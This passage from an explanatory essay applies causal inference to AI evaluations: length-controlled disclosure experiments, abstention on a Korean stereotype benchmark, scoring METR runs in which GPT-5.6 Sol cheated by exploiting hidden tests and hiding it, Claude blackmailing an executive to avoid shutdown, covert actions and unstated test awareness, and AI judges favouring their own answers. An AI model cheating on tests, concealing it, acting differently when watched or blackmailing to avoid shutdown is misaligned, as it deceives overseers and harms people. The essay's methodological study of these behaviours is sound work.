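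The two models' typical answers also differ about tenfold in length, so the regression relies heavily on its assumption about how disclosure changes with log length.

### Setting the length by instruction

Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) require an intermediate variable to be random before anyone conditions on it. An experimenter can come close to this by choosing the response length. Han did so with a neutral instruction in the system prompt (the text a model receives before the user's question) that asked for 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters.

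Han gave these instructions to the base model, the style-trained model and a third model that was trained on style and then on including the warnings. The prompt set grew to 192, which gave 608 answer–warning pairs for each model at each target. Every model received the same prompts at every target, so the type of question could not affect which length it was assigned.

Han let every answer end on its own, within a generous limit, rather than cutting answers off to enforce the length targets. A warning often comes in the last sentence, so truncation would have deleted warnings and created the effect under test.

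The analysis groups answers by the length requested, regardless of the length the model wrote. Medical researchers call this intention-to-treat analysis, because it keeps patients in their assigned group even if they stop taking the drug. It matters here because the models followed the length instruction to different degrees. At the 800-character target, the median answer was 1,062 characters for the base model and 620 for the warning-trained model. Grouping answers by actual length would have brought back the selection bias that the experiment was meant to remove.

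The table gives each model's disclosure rate minus the base model's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the style-trained model.

| Requested length | Style-trained, loose detector | Style-trained, strict detector | Warning-trained, loose | Warning-trained, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 characters | −2.0 (−4.1 to 0.2) | −1.0 (−2.7 to 0.7) | +59.7 | +61.5 |
| 200 characters | +0.7 (−1.6 to 2.9) | −0.3 (−2.3 to 1.6) | +70.7 | +76.5 |
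| 400 characters | −5.1 (−7.8 to −2.5) | −3.3 (−5.3 to −1.3) | +71.2 | +82.1 |
| 800 characters | −5.3 (−8.4 to −2.2) | −4.4 (−7.0 to −2.0) | +71.7 | +81.9 |

The gap between the style-trained model and the base model shrank from about 22 points to between 3 and 5 at the two longer targets, and was indistinguishable from zero at the two shorter ones. None of the eight estimates shows a reliable increase in warnings, so the experiment does not support the sign the regression produced.

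The near-zero gaps at 100 and 200 characters are the weaker evidence, because the style-trained model has little room to do worse if the base model seldom gives warnings in very short answers. Space isn't the only limit, however, since the warning-trained model beat the base model by about 60 points even at 100 characters.

For the warning-trained model, the regression and the experiment point in the same direction. Adjusting for length raised the model's coefficient in the regression, and in the experiment the model did far better than the base model at every assigned length. This only weakly supports the regression, because the warning-trained model also writes short answers, and the collider bias described above would therefore raise its coefficient too.

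### Why length may still not be the mediator

Han concludes that length is sufficient to reproduce most of the gap. Without any fine-tuning, the base model leaves out most of the warnings that the style-trained model leaves out when it is asked to be brief. But length is the mediator only if the training removed the warnings by shortening the answers, and the same results could arise if the training had worked partly in another way.

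Suppose the base model gives 30% of the required warnings in long answers and 10% in short ones. Suppose also that the style training makes warnings seem out of place in a chat, so the trained model gives 10% at any length.

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 30% |
| Style-trained model | 10% | 10% |

With no length requirement, the base model writes long answers and the trained model writes short ones, and the gap in warnings is 20 points. The gap is still 20 points when both models have to write long answers, so the training would have removed the warnings even if it had left the length of the answers unchanged. The gap disappears when both have to write short answers, which could wrongly suggest that length explains all of it.

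The longer targets are therefore more informative, and the gap of 3 to 5 points there suggests that the real models are far from this extreme case. However, the experiment did not include the decisive comparison, at the base model's usual length of about 1,480 characters. Even at the highest target, the base model's median was 1,062 characters, so the gap at its usual length could be larger than the gap at 800 characters.

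Survey researchers have met the same problem. Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, consider surveys that ask people to choose between hypothetical election candidates with randomly assigned attributes. If the survey leaves out the candidates' party, a candidate's race may affect votes because respondents infer party from race. Researchers often estimate the effect of race once without stating a party and once with a randomly assigned party, then attribute the difference to this inference. Aklin and colleagues point out that the difference combines the indirect effect with any interaction between race and party. In their experiment on mayoral candidates, the difference did not always correspond to an indirect effect.

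The corresponding difference in Han's study is 17 to 19 points, which is the 22-point gap minus the 3 to 5 points that remain. This difference likewise combines an effect through length with any difference in how the two models respond to length. It also mixes two prompt sets, because the 22-point gap comes from the 48 prompts and the 3- to 5-point gaps come from the 192.

Aklin and colleagues also assume what they call the manipulation exclusion restriction. In their study, voters who read that a candidate is a Democrat must react as they would if they had inferred it. In Han's study, an answer that is short because of an instruction must contain the same warnings as an equally short answer from a model trained to be brief.

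Another of Han's experiments gives some reason to doubt this. It used the original long answers, cut to the length of the style-trained targets, as training examples. Cutting them reduced the share with a hedge from 51.5% to 23.5%, and the share with a clarifying question from 33.7% to 8.7%. Models trained on these short examples still wrote answers of about 1,300 characters. So shortening text can change its content, and different ways of making a model brief have different results. A request for 800 characters might likewise bring back the base model's report-like manner and the warnings that come with it.

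Aklin and colleagues propose a check that would suit this case. They add a group in which nobody sets the mediator, then test whether the results of the other experiments correctly predict that group's outcomes. For the base model, this would mean requesting each length as often as the model naturally produces it, including lengths near 1,500 characters. If the model then gave warnings at a different rate than it did without the instruction, the instruction must be changing something besides length.

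Two measurement problems affect all the disclosure results. First, the detectors agree much more on some models than on others. The strict detector confirmed 68% of the warnings that the looser one found in the base model's answers, 44% in the style-trained model's and 99% in the warning-trained model's. Second, Han has not compared either detector with human judgements, so the direction of the changes is more certain than their exact size.

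Han also did not verify which model produced the disclosure answers. The test program took the model's name from its own settings and never queried the server for the checkpoint, or saved version of the model, it was running. Different models also ran at different times on the same local network port. In the preprint, Han retracts an earlier claim to have checked this, but the closing note on reproducibility still includes it.

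A checkpoint mix-up seems unlikely in the original runs, where median answer length differed about thirteenfold across the models. It would be harder to notice in the assigned-length runs, because the instruction makes the models' answers more alike. If one checkpoint had answered for both the base and the style-trained model, the gap would have been near zero, as it was at the two shorter targets. The gaps at 400 and 800 characters are evidence against a mix-up, but they can't rule it out for every run.

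### A bias score that rises when biased answers fall

Han also measured abstention on KoBBQ, a Korean benchmark of social stereotypes. Han used 8,139 ambiguous items, each of which describes a situation without enough information to answer the question that follows. For example, the passage might mention an older and a younger job applicant, and the question might be which of them struggled with the software. The options are the stereotyped person, the other person and "unknown", which is the correct answer.

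After the style training, a separate safety stage trained the model on 2,757 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The results before and after that stage seem to contradict each other.

| | Style checkpoint | Safety checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions, out of all scored items | 80.1% | 92.8% |
| Stereotyped answers, out of all scored items | 17.2% | 6.7% |
| Stereotyped answers, out of answered items | 86.2% | 93.0% |

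The safety stage changed which items the model answers, so scoring only the answered items conditions on an intermediate feature. The last row is scored this way, as is usual for such benchmarks, so the higher bias it shows may not mean that the safety stage made the model more prejudiced. Discarding test runs because of what the model did in them causes the same problem.

Han's item-by-item comparison shows where the rise came from. The style checkpoint gave 1,397 stereotyped answers. After the safety stage, 827 of them had become abstentions, 517 were still stereotyped, 10 named the other person, and 43 couldn't be read by the scoring program. Only 11 abstentions and 7 answers naming the other person became stereotyped.

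The share rose because the safety stage removed counter-stereotyped answers at a higher rate than stereotyped ones. The style checkpoint had given 223 counter-stereotyped answers, in which it named the other person. The safety checkpoint gave no readable answer on 83% of those items, compared with 62% of the items where the style checkpoint had given a stereotyped answer.

Han ran a permutation test to see how large a gap could arise in this way. Randomly reassigning the checkpoint labels gave a typical range of 4.7 to 7.0 points, which includes the observed rise of 6.8 points. Han treats this only as a diagnostic because the test assumes independent items, and many of the items share a template. The case against the usual score doesn't depend on the test, since the two checkpoints answered largely different sets of items.

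### The items that both checkpoints answered

Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, proposed a way to take an intermediate feature into account without this kind of selection. They group units by the pair of values the feature would take under the two treatments, and call these groups principal strata. In a drug trial, for instance, a patient might survive with either treatment, only with the new one, only with the old one, or with neither. The treatment a patient receives doesn't change the patient's group, so comparing the treatments within a group gives a causal effect.

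The method is useful when an outcome exists for only some of the units. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, considers a drug's effect on quality of life in a trial where some patients die. Patients who die have no quality of life to measure, so only those who would survive under both treatments have both outcomes. *A First Course in Causal Inference* calls the effect among them the survivor average causal effect. An abstention poses the same problem for a stereotype score, because it is neither a stereotyped nor a counter-stereotyped answer.

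In an ordinary trial, nobody can observe which patients belong to this group, because each patient receives only one of the treatments. On a panel at the University of Pennsylvania's 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials, the statistician Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen raised this objection about people who would catch HIV with or without a vaccine. Fellow panellist Devan Mehrotra defended the method, which he had used in a vaccine trial. *Identifying Principal Stratum Causal Effects Conditional on a Post-treatment Intermediate Response* (2021) notes that estimating an effect in such a group requires further assumptions.

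A benchmark largely avoids the difficulty because both checkpoints can answer the same item. Han's published counts are enough to sort all 8,139 items into the four strata if unreadable replies are treated as unanswered.

| Which checkpoint answered | Items | Stereotyped before safety stage | Stereotyped after safety stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 564 | 527 (93.4%) | 524 (92.9%) |
| Style checkpoint only | 1,056 | 870 (82.4%) | no answer |
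| Safety checkpoint only | 11 | no answer | 11 (100%) |
| Neither | 6,508 | no answer | no answer |

On the 564 items that both checkpoints answered, the number of stereotyped answers went from 527 to 524 after the safety stage, and the model made the same choice on 547 of the items. The style checkpoint's 86.2% share of stereotyped answers is an average over these items, where the share was 93.4%, and 1,056 items that only it answered, where the share was 82.4%. After the safety stage, the model no longer answered those 1,056 items, so the overall share rose to about 93% even though its choices on the remaining items hardly changed.

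This comparison estimates how the safety stage affected the choice of person only on items that both checkpoints would answer. Those items make up 7% of the benchmark and are probably unusual, since the model kept answering them after training that encouraged it to abstain. The comparison leaves out the 1,056 items on which the safety stage led the model to abstain, where the stage had most of its effect. It also can't show which person the safety checkpoint would have named on those items if it had had to answer.

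Critics of principal stratification raise similar concerns in medicine. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* notes that a stratum effect applies to an unknown subset of the population, and that the effect's role in decisions may be unclear when the subset is small. In the Korean study the subset is known, but a company that wants to know how often its users will get a stereotyped answer still needs the rate over all items, which fell from 17.2% to 6.7%.

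The strata are also less stable than they appear in the table. On a separate panel of 1,402 items, Han rotated the positions of the answer options and found that 7.8% of items changed between an answer and an abstention, which is a large proportion when the group of interest contains only 7% of the items. Of the safety checkpoint's 148 unreadable replies, 42 actually chose a person, so a better scoring program would move some items between strata. Retraining the safety stage with two other random seeds raised the proportion of unreadable replies from 1.8% to 7.2% and 9.3%, so the strata are specific to this pair of checkpoints.

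### Separating the answer rate from the share

Han calls the rate of stereotyped answers over all scored items the absolute stereotyped exposure, S. It is the product of the answer rate, A, and the stereotyped share of answers, L:

S = A × L

If the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for before and after, and Δ for the change between them, then

ΔS = L₀ΔA + A₁ΔL

The first term is the change in exposure if only the answer rate had moved, and the second is the rest of the change. In the safety stage, A fell from 19.9% to 7.2% and L rose from 86.2% to 93.0%. The first term is 0.862 × (−12.7), or −11.0 points, and the second is 0.072 × 6.8, or +0.5 points. Exposure therefore fell by 10.5 points.

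The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any data and can't show what caused the change. The change can also be divided by using the new share in the first term and the old answer rate in the second, which gives −11.8 and +1.4 points, with the same sum. Han's version makes the second term small whenever training leaves few answers, because it multiplies the change in share by the new answer rate.

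BBQ, the English benchmark on which KoBBQ is based, scores ambiguous questions by rescaling the share to run from −1 to 1 and multiplying it by the answer rate. By that formula, the score falls from 0.14 to 0.06 after the safety stage, although the rescaled share alone rises from 0.72 to 0.86.

In seventeen comparisons between a trained checkpoint and the base model, the answer-rate term ranged from −13.4 to +1.5 points, while the share term ranged from 0 to +0.45. Han concludes that exposure changed mainly because the models answered more or less often. He does not infer that the models' underlying preferences stayed the same, because training helped select the items used to calculate each share.

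The style training had a much smaller effect on exposure than the safety stage. Han ran it with three random seeds, and the answer rate rose by 1.3, 0.5 and 0.7 points. Only the first increase was distinguishable from zero. Three control models, trained on the same prompts with the original long answers, had answer rates 1.4 to 1.6 points below the base model's. The average difference between the two groups was 2.3 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.6. This is good evidence that the form of the training answers matters, but three runs per group are too few to estimate well how much the effect varies between runs.

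An experimenter could test whether the safety stage changed the model's preferences by removing the "unknown" option for both checkpoints, which would set answering from outside, as Han did with length. Both checkpoints would then answer every item, so the comparison would involve no selection. The result would be a controlled direct effect with answering fixed at "yes". It would describe forced choices, which may differ from the choices a model makes when it can abstain.

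## Dropping or sorting test runs by what the model did

An AI agent can pass a programming test without doing the work, for example by finding the expected answer in a hidden file. Evaluators then have to decide whether and how to score that run. Leaving it out is much like scoring only the questions a model answered, as the usual bias score did in the Korean study, because in both cases the model's behaviour determines which results are counted.

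In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as behaviour that improves the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. On one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

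### Three time horizons for one model

METR expresses ability as a 50% time horizon. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined this as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve for its probability of success on a task of length t. In simplified form, the curve is

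P(success) = logistic(β × (log h − log t)),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, and a model may finish them much faster.

METR calculated Sol's horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
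|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Scored as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or four and a half doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original trend, so the choice of scoring rule shifts Sol's position on that trend by about 18 months. It also determines whether Sol ranks above or below Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which earlier had a horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

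The intervals don't cover this uncertainty, because each was calculated under a single scoring rule. The interval of 5 to 40 hours contains neither of the other two estimates. METR's overall judgement was that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks. It based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on these estimates. This judgement makes the highest estimate hard to believe, but it doesn't show that the lowest is correct.

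METR's policy is to publish a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. In early September 2026, its public tracker still had no entry for Sol, and the latest addition dated from 8 May. A larger update followed in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations. Newsroom America reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should help with estimates above 16 hours, but automatic scoring still requires a rule for runs in which the model cheated. In one of the open-ended tasks, models design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then score. Because people do the scoring, there is no hidden test suite for a model to extract, although it could still try to mislead the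 graders.

### What discarding assumes

Suppose a model makes 100 runs and would solve 30 of them if it never cheated. It cheats in 5 of those 30 and in 50 of the other 70.

| | Honest attempt would succeed | Honest attempt would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cheats | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| Model does not cheat | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The honest success rate is 30%. Discarding the cheating runs leaves 25 successes in 45 runs, or 56%. Keeping all 100 runs gives 25% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success.

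Discarding the runs with cheating gives a success rate nearly double the honest one, because the model cheats mostly where it would otherwise fail. The evaluator discards 50 runs that would have failed without cheating and 5 that would have succeeded. In a causal graph, cheating is a collider because it depends on both the model's willingness to cheat and how an honest attempt would go. Keeping only the runs without cheating therefore selects for runs that were going well.

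The evaluator can't see how the 55 cheating runs would have ended. If q is the share of them that would have succeeded honestly, then

honest rate = 25% + 55% × q.

Each scoring rule implies a value for q. Scoring cheating as failure sets q to 0, and scoring it as success sets q to 1. Since q must be between 0 and 1, the honest rate must be between 25% and 80%. Economists call such limits Manski bounds, after Charles Manski, who developed them for missing data. They require no assumption about why the model cheats, and the distance between them always equals the share of runs with cheating. If the model had cheated in 4% of its runs, the choice of rule could have changed the result by at most 4 percentage points.

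Discarding the cheating runs sets q to 25/45, or 56%, because it assumes they would have succeeded as often as the others did. That assumption holds only if the model is equally likely to cheat whether or not an honest attempt would succeed. In the example, the model cheats in 17% of the runs it could have solved honestly and in 71% of those it couldn't.

An evaluator who finds that assumption too strong may still accept that the model is at least as likely to cheat when an honest attempt would fail as when it would succeed. Then q is at most 56%, and the honest rate lies between 25% and 56%, so discarding gives an upper limit instead of an estimate. This weaker assumption suits a model that tries a task, gets stuck and looks for a way around it, but it would be wrong for a model that can find an exploit only in problems it understands well enough to solve.

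The choice of rule can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model never cheats and solves 50 of the same 100 runs, so it scores 50% under every rule. Discarding the runs with cheating puts the cheating model ahead, 56% to 50%, although it would score only 30% without cheating. Since 50% lies within the cheating model's bounds, the scores alone can't determine which model is more capable. If the second model had solved 85 runs, it would be ahead for every value of q.

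The lower bound can fail if reviewers miss some of the cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. Suppose the reviewers missed 10 of the 50 cheating runs in which an honest attempt would have failed, and the automatic scorer passed all 10. Scoring the detected cheating as failure would then give 35%, which is above the honest rate and so not a lower bound. This is a risk with Sol, which The Decoder reports tried to hide what it had done. The upper bound still holds if reviewers miss cheating, provided the evaluator counts every detected attempt to cheat as a success, even if the exploit didn't work.

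The choice of rule also depends on what is being estimated. A company that wants to know how often the model will deliver an honest solution when it behaves normally needs the 25%, and METR's usual rule is right for that purpose. The 30% is how often the model could succeed if something kept it from cheating. The difference between two models on that measure is a controlled direct effect, with cheating fixed at "no". METR was testing Sol's capability, so the success rate with cheating prevented is closer to what it wanted, and its usual rule gives only a lower bound for that rate.

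### From success rates to a horizon

A time horizon is calculated from success rates on many tasks, so the harm from discarding runs depends on how many of those rates it changes. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model would always solve a task honestly, or never would, discarding some of its runs doesn't change its success rate on that task, as long as at least one run without cheating remains. The bias comes from tasks with mixed results and tasks on which the model cheated in every run.

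The second source was serious for Sol because discarding runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. There were few such tasks to begin with. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, which amounts to 30 runs at six runs per task. When the long tasks drop out, the results on shorter tasks determine the curve, and the horizon depends on extending that curve past the data. This is a version of the overlap problem that arises when two models never write answers of similar length.

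Extending the curve relies on METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption in a re-analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but was close to linear elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This bend is far below Sol's range, but it shows that the relation can depart from a straight line, and a suite with five tasks over 16 hours has little power to detect a bend at 70 or 270 hours.

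The bounds on success rates also don't carry over exactly to the horizon. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and 60% of eight-hour tasks. The log-odds of success fall from 2.20 to 0.41 over those three doublings, or about 0.60 per doubling, and reach zero (a 50% success rate) at 12.8 hours. Now suppose the evaluator rescores some cheating runs on the one-hour tasks as successes, raising the rate there to 99%. The curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at 9.8 hours, so the extra successes lower the horizon. Something like this may have happened on individual tasks in Sol's evaluation, even though counting cheating as success greatly increased the horizon overall. The figures of 11.3 and 270 hours are therefore a good guide to how much the treatment of cheating matters, but they are not strict limits on Sol's honest horizon.

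### Running the test again without the exploit

The evaluators can avoid guessing q by closing the loophole and rerunning the test. This rules out cheating by changing the test itself, much as Han set length by instruction.

The repeat has to include the runs that were already clean. Suppose all 100 runs in the example were attempts at a single task, on which an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time. Repeating all of them would give about 30 successes. Repeating only the 55 cheating runs would give about 16 or 17, which, added to the 25 from the first round, makes nearly 42. That total is too high because runs that had gone well were overrepresented among the clean runs in the first round. If the exploit stays open and the evaluators rerun each cheating attempt until they get a clean one, the success rate approaches 56%, the same as if they had discarded the cheating runs.

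A repeat with the exploit removed can also underestimate what the model can do. METR limits each run's time and the amount of text a model may generate, and a model could spend much of its allowance looking for the missing exploit. Its success rate would then be lower than if it had worked on the task from the start. An instruction not to cheat might prevent this, and METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can influence how often models cheat. But the instruction could also make a model avoid legitimate shortcuts. Comparing runs with and without the instruction on tasks that have no exploit would show whether this happens.

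Comparing two models only on tasks where neither cheated is a worse substitute here than the corresponding comparison was for the Korean benchmark. If cheating is most common on long tasks, this comparison removes the tasks that matter most for the horizon. The set of tasks would also vary from run to run, because a model may cheat in only two of its six attempts at a task.

### Sorting runs by stated test awareness

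A related problem for evaluators who look for harmful behaviour is that a model may behave well because it suspects a test, and then behave worse in real use. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the situation looks like a test. It therefore seems natural to compare the runs that contain such a remark with those that don't.

*Agentic Misalignment*, published by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic in June 2025, compares runs by whether the model said it was being tested. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The model could use the affair to blackmail him. In one version, the researchers asked the model to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed him in 55.1%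 of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested.

The 49-point difference is an association between two things the model did. It equals the effect of the model believing it is being tested only if nothing else connects the statement with the blackmail, and something else could connect them in at least two ways.

Sorting runs by whether the model says it is being tested can mislead when the scenario affects both what the model says and whether it misbehaves. Suppose an evaluator runs a model 100 times each in a contrived scenario and a realistic one. The contrived scenario offers a harmless way out, so the model never misbehaves there. In the realistic scenario, it misbehaves 60% of the time, whether or not it says it is being tested.

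| | Says it is a test | Misbehaves | Does not say so | Misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrived scenario | 90 runs | 0 | 10 runs | 0 |
| Realistic scenario | 10 runs | 6 | 90 runs | 54 |
| Both | 100 runs | 6 | 100 runs | 54 |

The split is 6% against 54%, close to Anthropic's figures, even though the model's belief has no effect in either scenario. Comparing runs within each scenario would remove the difference. Even if every run uses the same scenario, chance differences early in the model's reasoning can still affect both what it believes and what it does. For instance, reading the company's rules carefully at the start of a run might make the model both more suspicious of the set-up and less willing to break those rules.

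The statement may also follow from the decision. Suppose a model chooses blackmail in 40 out of 100 runs for reasons unrelated to testing, then describes the scenario in a way that fits its choice. It calls the scenario real in 36 of the 40 blackmail runs and in 15 of the other 60, and calls it a test in the rest. The blackmail rate is then 36 out of 51 (71%) in the runs it calls real and 4 out of 49 (8%) in the runs it calls a test. Lynch and colleagues note that their result could mislead if Claude tends to call a scenario real in exactly the cases where it blackmails. This could happen even when the statement comes before the action in the text, because the model may already be likely to take that action before it writes anything about the situation.

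Both of these can exaggerate the effect of the belief. When a model suspects a test without mentioning it, the effect looks smaller than it is. Suppose a model believes it is being tested in 60 runs out of 100, and misbehaves in 10% of those and 50% of the other 40. The belief therefore reduces misbehaviour by 40 percentage points. If the model mentions its suspicion in only half of the 60 runs, the remaining 70 runs include 23 cases of misbehaviour, or 33%. Sorting runs by whether the model mentions its suspicion then shows a difference of only 23 points.

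The rate at which models suspect a test without saying so may be changing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. Sol could be recognising tests less often, but OpenAI cautions in its system card, the safety document it publishes with a model, that Sol could also be recognising them without revealing it. METR observed substantial situational awareness in Sol and reasoning about the test environment, so a low rate of explicit statements is weak evidence that Sol took its tests for real work.

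The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi comments in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the earlier model was already highly aware of evaluations, including when it didn't say so. If that is right, the runs in which a model doesn't say it is being tested contain a different mix of aware and unaware runs for each model, and comparing the models on those runs alone would be misleading.

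Dropping every run in which the model mentions a test can bias the measured misbehaviour rate, even if the aim is to keep only runs in which the model thinks the stakes are real. Suppose a training change leaves misbehaviour at 20 runs out of 100, but the model now remarks on being tested in 50 of the 80 runs in which it behaves well, having never done so before. Dropping those 50 runs makes the misbehaviour rate appear to rise from 20% to 40% (20 of the remaining 50 runs), although the model misbehaves as often as it did before. Developers who filter training samples by something the model wrote face a similar selection problem.

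### Changing what the model believes

To estimate how a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behavior, an experimenter has to change that belief and leave the rest of the situation alone. The simplest way is to randomly assign whether the prompt describes the situation as a test or as real use. Random assignment rules out common causes of the description and the model's behavior, and the model's decision can't influence the description because the experimenter wrote it.

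In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI intervened on the model's reasoning instead. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, studies covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about principles against such behaviour before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test runs for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so the improvement might partly reflect better recognition of tests.

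Test awareness is a mediator here, so comparing the models before and after training only on runs that don't mention testing would condition on it. The researchers edited the models' written reasoning to include or exclude awareness of being tested, then measured what the models did next. Covert actions became less common when the reasoning included this awareness and more common when it didn't. The researchers concluded that they couldn't rule out that test awareness contributed to the measured improvement.

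The size of that contribution depends on how much the awareness changes behaviour and how much more common training made it. For example, if training raised the share of aware runs from 10% to 40%, and awareness lowered the rate of covert actions from 15% to 5%, this route would account for a drop of 0.3 × 10, or 3 percentage points.

For awareness to explain all of o3's improvement, the model would have to be aware in at least 97% of runs after training, whether it mentioned this or not. This estimate uses the published totals and assumes that training changed only how often the model was aware, and that awareness never increases covert actions. Unaware runs would then have a covert-action rate of at least 13%, the original average. For the overall rate to be 0.4% after training, at most 0.4/13 of the runs, or about 3%, could be unaware. Awareness is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation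 unless unmentioned awareness is very common, a possibility that later findings about OpenAI's models make harder to dismiss.

Editing the reasoning may change more than the belief. A sentence saying that the scenario is a test can also remind the model of rules, and deleting such a sentence can remove a pause in which the model would have reconsidered. The model also continues from text it might not have written, which could affect its behaviour whatever the text is about. The experiment therefore depends on the manipulation exclusion restriction of Aklin and colleagues, which requires the model to react to an inserted belief as it would to one it had formed from the evidence.

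Prompts have a similar weakness. Telling a model "this is a real deployment" may make it more suspicious, since real users seldom say so. If the model disbelieves the prompt in many runs, comparing the assigned groups still measures the prompt's effect, but this will understate the effect of the belief. Restricting the comparison to runs where the model's output accepts the prompt would bring back the selection problem.

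A third way is activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it runs. Tim Hua and colleagues tested it in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (October 2025). They first trained a model to add type hints, notes on the kind of data each variable holds, to its Python code more often in tests than in deployment. Steering then made the model act as if deployed even when a cue marked the situation as a test. The researchers knew how the model behaved without the cue, so they could check the steered behaviour against it.

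Most studies of harmful behaviour can't include a check this strong, because nobody knows in advance how an ordinary model would behave without suspicion. But type hints are harmless, and steering that removes suspicion without otherwise changing coding style might still weaken a model's caution about blackmail. It can help to also steer the model with an equally strong pattern unrelated to testing. If steering against awareness raises misbehaviour from 5% to 15% and the unrelated pattern raises it to 12%, most of the increase probably comes from disturbing the model rather than from removing its suspicion.

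Evaluators who mainly want to know how a model will behave in use may not need to estimate the effect of its beliefs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used a method it calls deployment simulation. According to Transformer, researchers take real conversations with an earlier model and let the new model respond. On coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, Sol did something about once in 400 tasks that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. If real requests make the model suspicious, the result should include the effect of that suspicion, because it would also be present in use, provided that the replay itself adds no signs of a test. The drawback is that ordinary requests seldom create an opportunity for severe harm. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing no example of it.

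## Testing whether AI judges favour their own answers

Developers often ask an AI judge to score answers from several models, including its own. If the judge's own answers score highest, it may be favouring them, or they may be better. Self-preference is the part of the score difference that isn't explained by the quality of the answers.

Here the cause is whether the judge wrote the answer, and the outcome is the judge's score. Quality is a mediator, because a stronger model writes better answers. The raw gap between the judge's scores for its own answers and for others' answers is the total effect of authorship. Self-preference is the direct effect, so the analyst has to condition on quality to measure it. That requires an accurate measure of quality as well as the usual assumptions for a direct effect.

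### A false preference from noisy ratings

Suppose a judge has no self-preference and scores every answer at its true quality. Let A be 1 for the judge's own answers and 0 for other models' answers. Q is true quality, S is the judge's score and H is a human rating:

Q = A + e

S = Q

H = Q + v

The terms e and v are independent and standard normal. The judge's own answers are better by 1 on average, and the noise in the human ratings is as large as the spread of quality within each author group.

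An analyst now regresses S on A and H, to see whether the judge gives its own answers higher scores than equally rated answers by others. Knowing A and H, one knows H − A, which equals e + v. That sum has variance 2, and e accounts for half, so the best guess of e is (H − A)/2. Therefore

E[S | A, H] = A + (H − A)/2 = A/2 + H/2.

The coefficient on A is 0.5, although the true self-preference is zero. Controlling for the ratings has removed only half of the quality gap.

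Suppose people rated two answers 1, one written by the judge and one by another model. The judge's answers have an average quality of 1, so the best guess of its answer's quality is also 1. Other models' answers average 0, so a rating of 1 is probably partly luck, and the best guess for that answer is 0.5. The judge is therefore correct to score its own answer half a point higher.

In general, the false preference is the quality gap times 1 − r, where r is the share of the variation in ratings within an author group that reflects true quality. Averaging four independent ratings of each answer raises r from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers the false preference to 0.2 times the gap, but rating more answers doesn't help. The false preference is negative if the judge's answers are worse than its rivals', so noisy ratings make strong models look biased towards themselves and weak models look biased against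 themselves.

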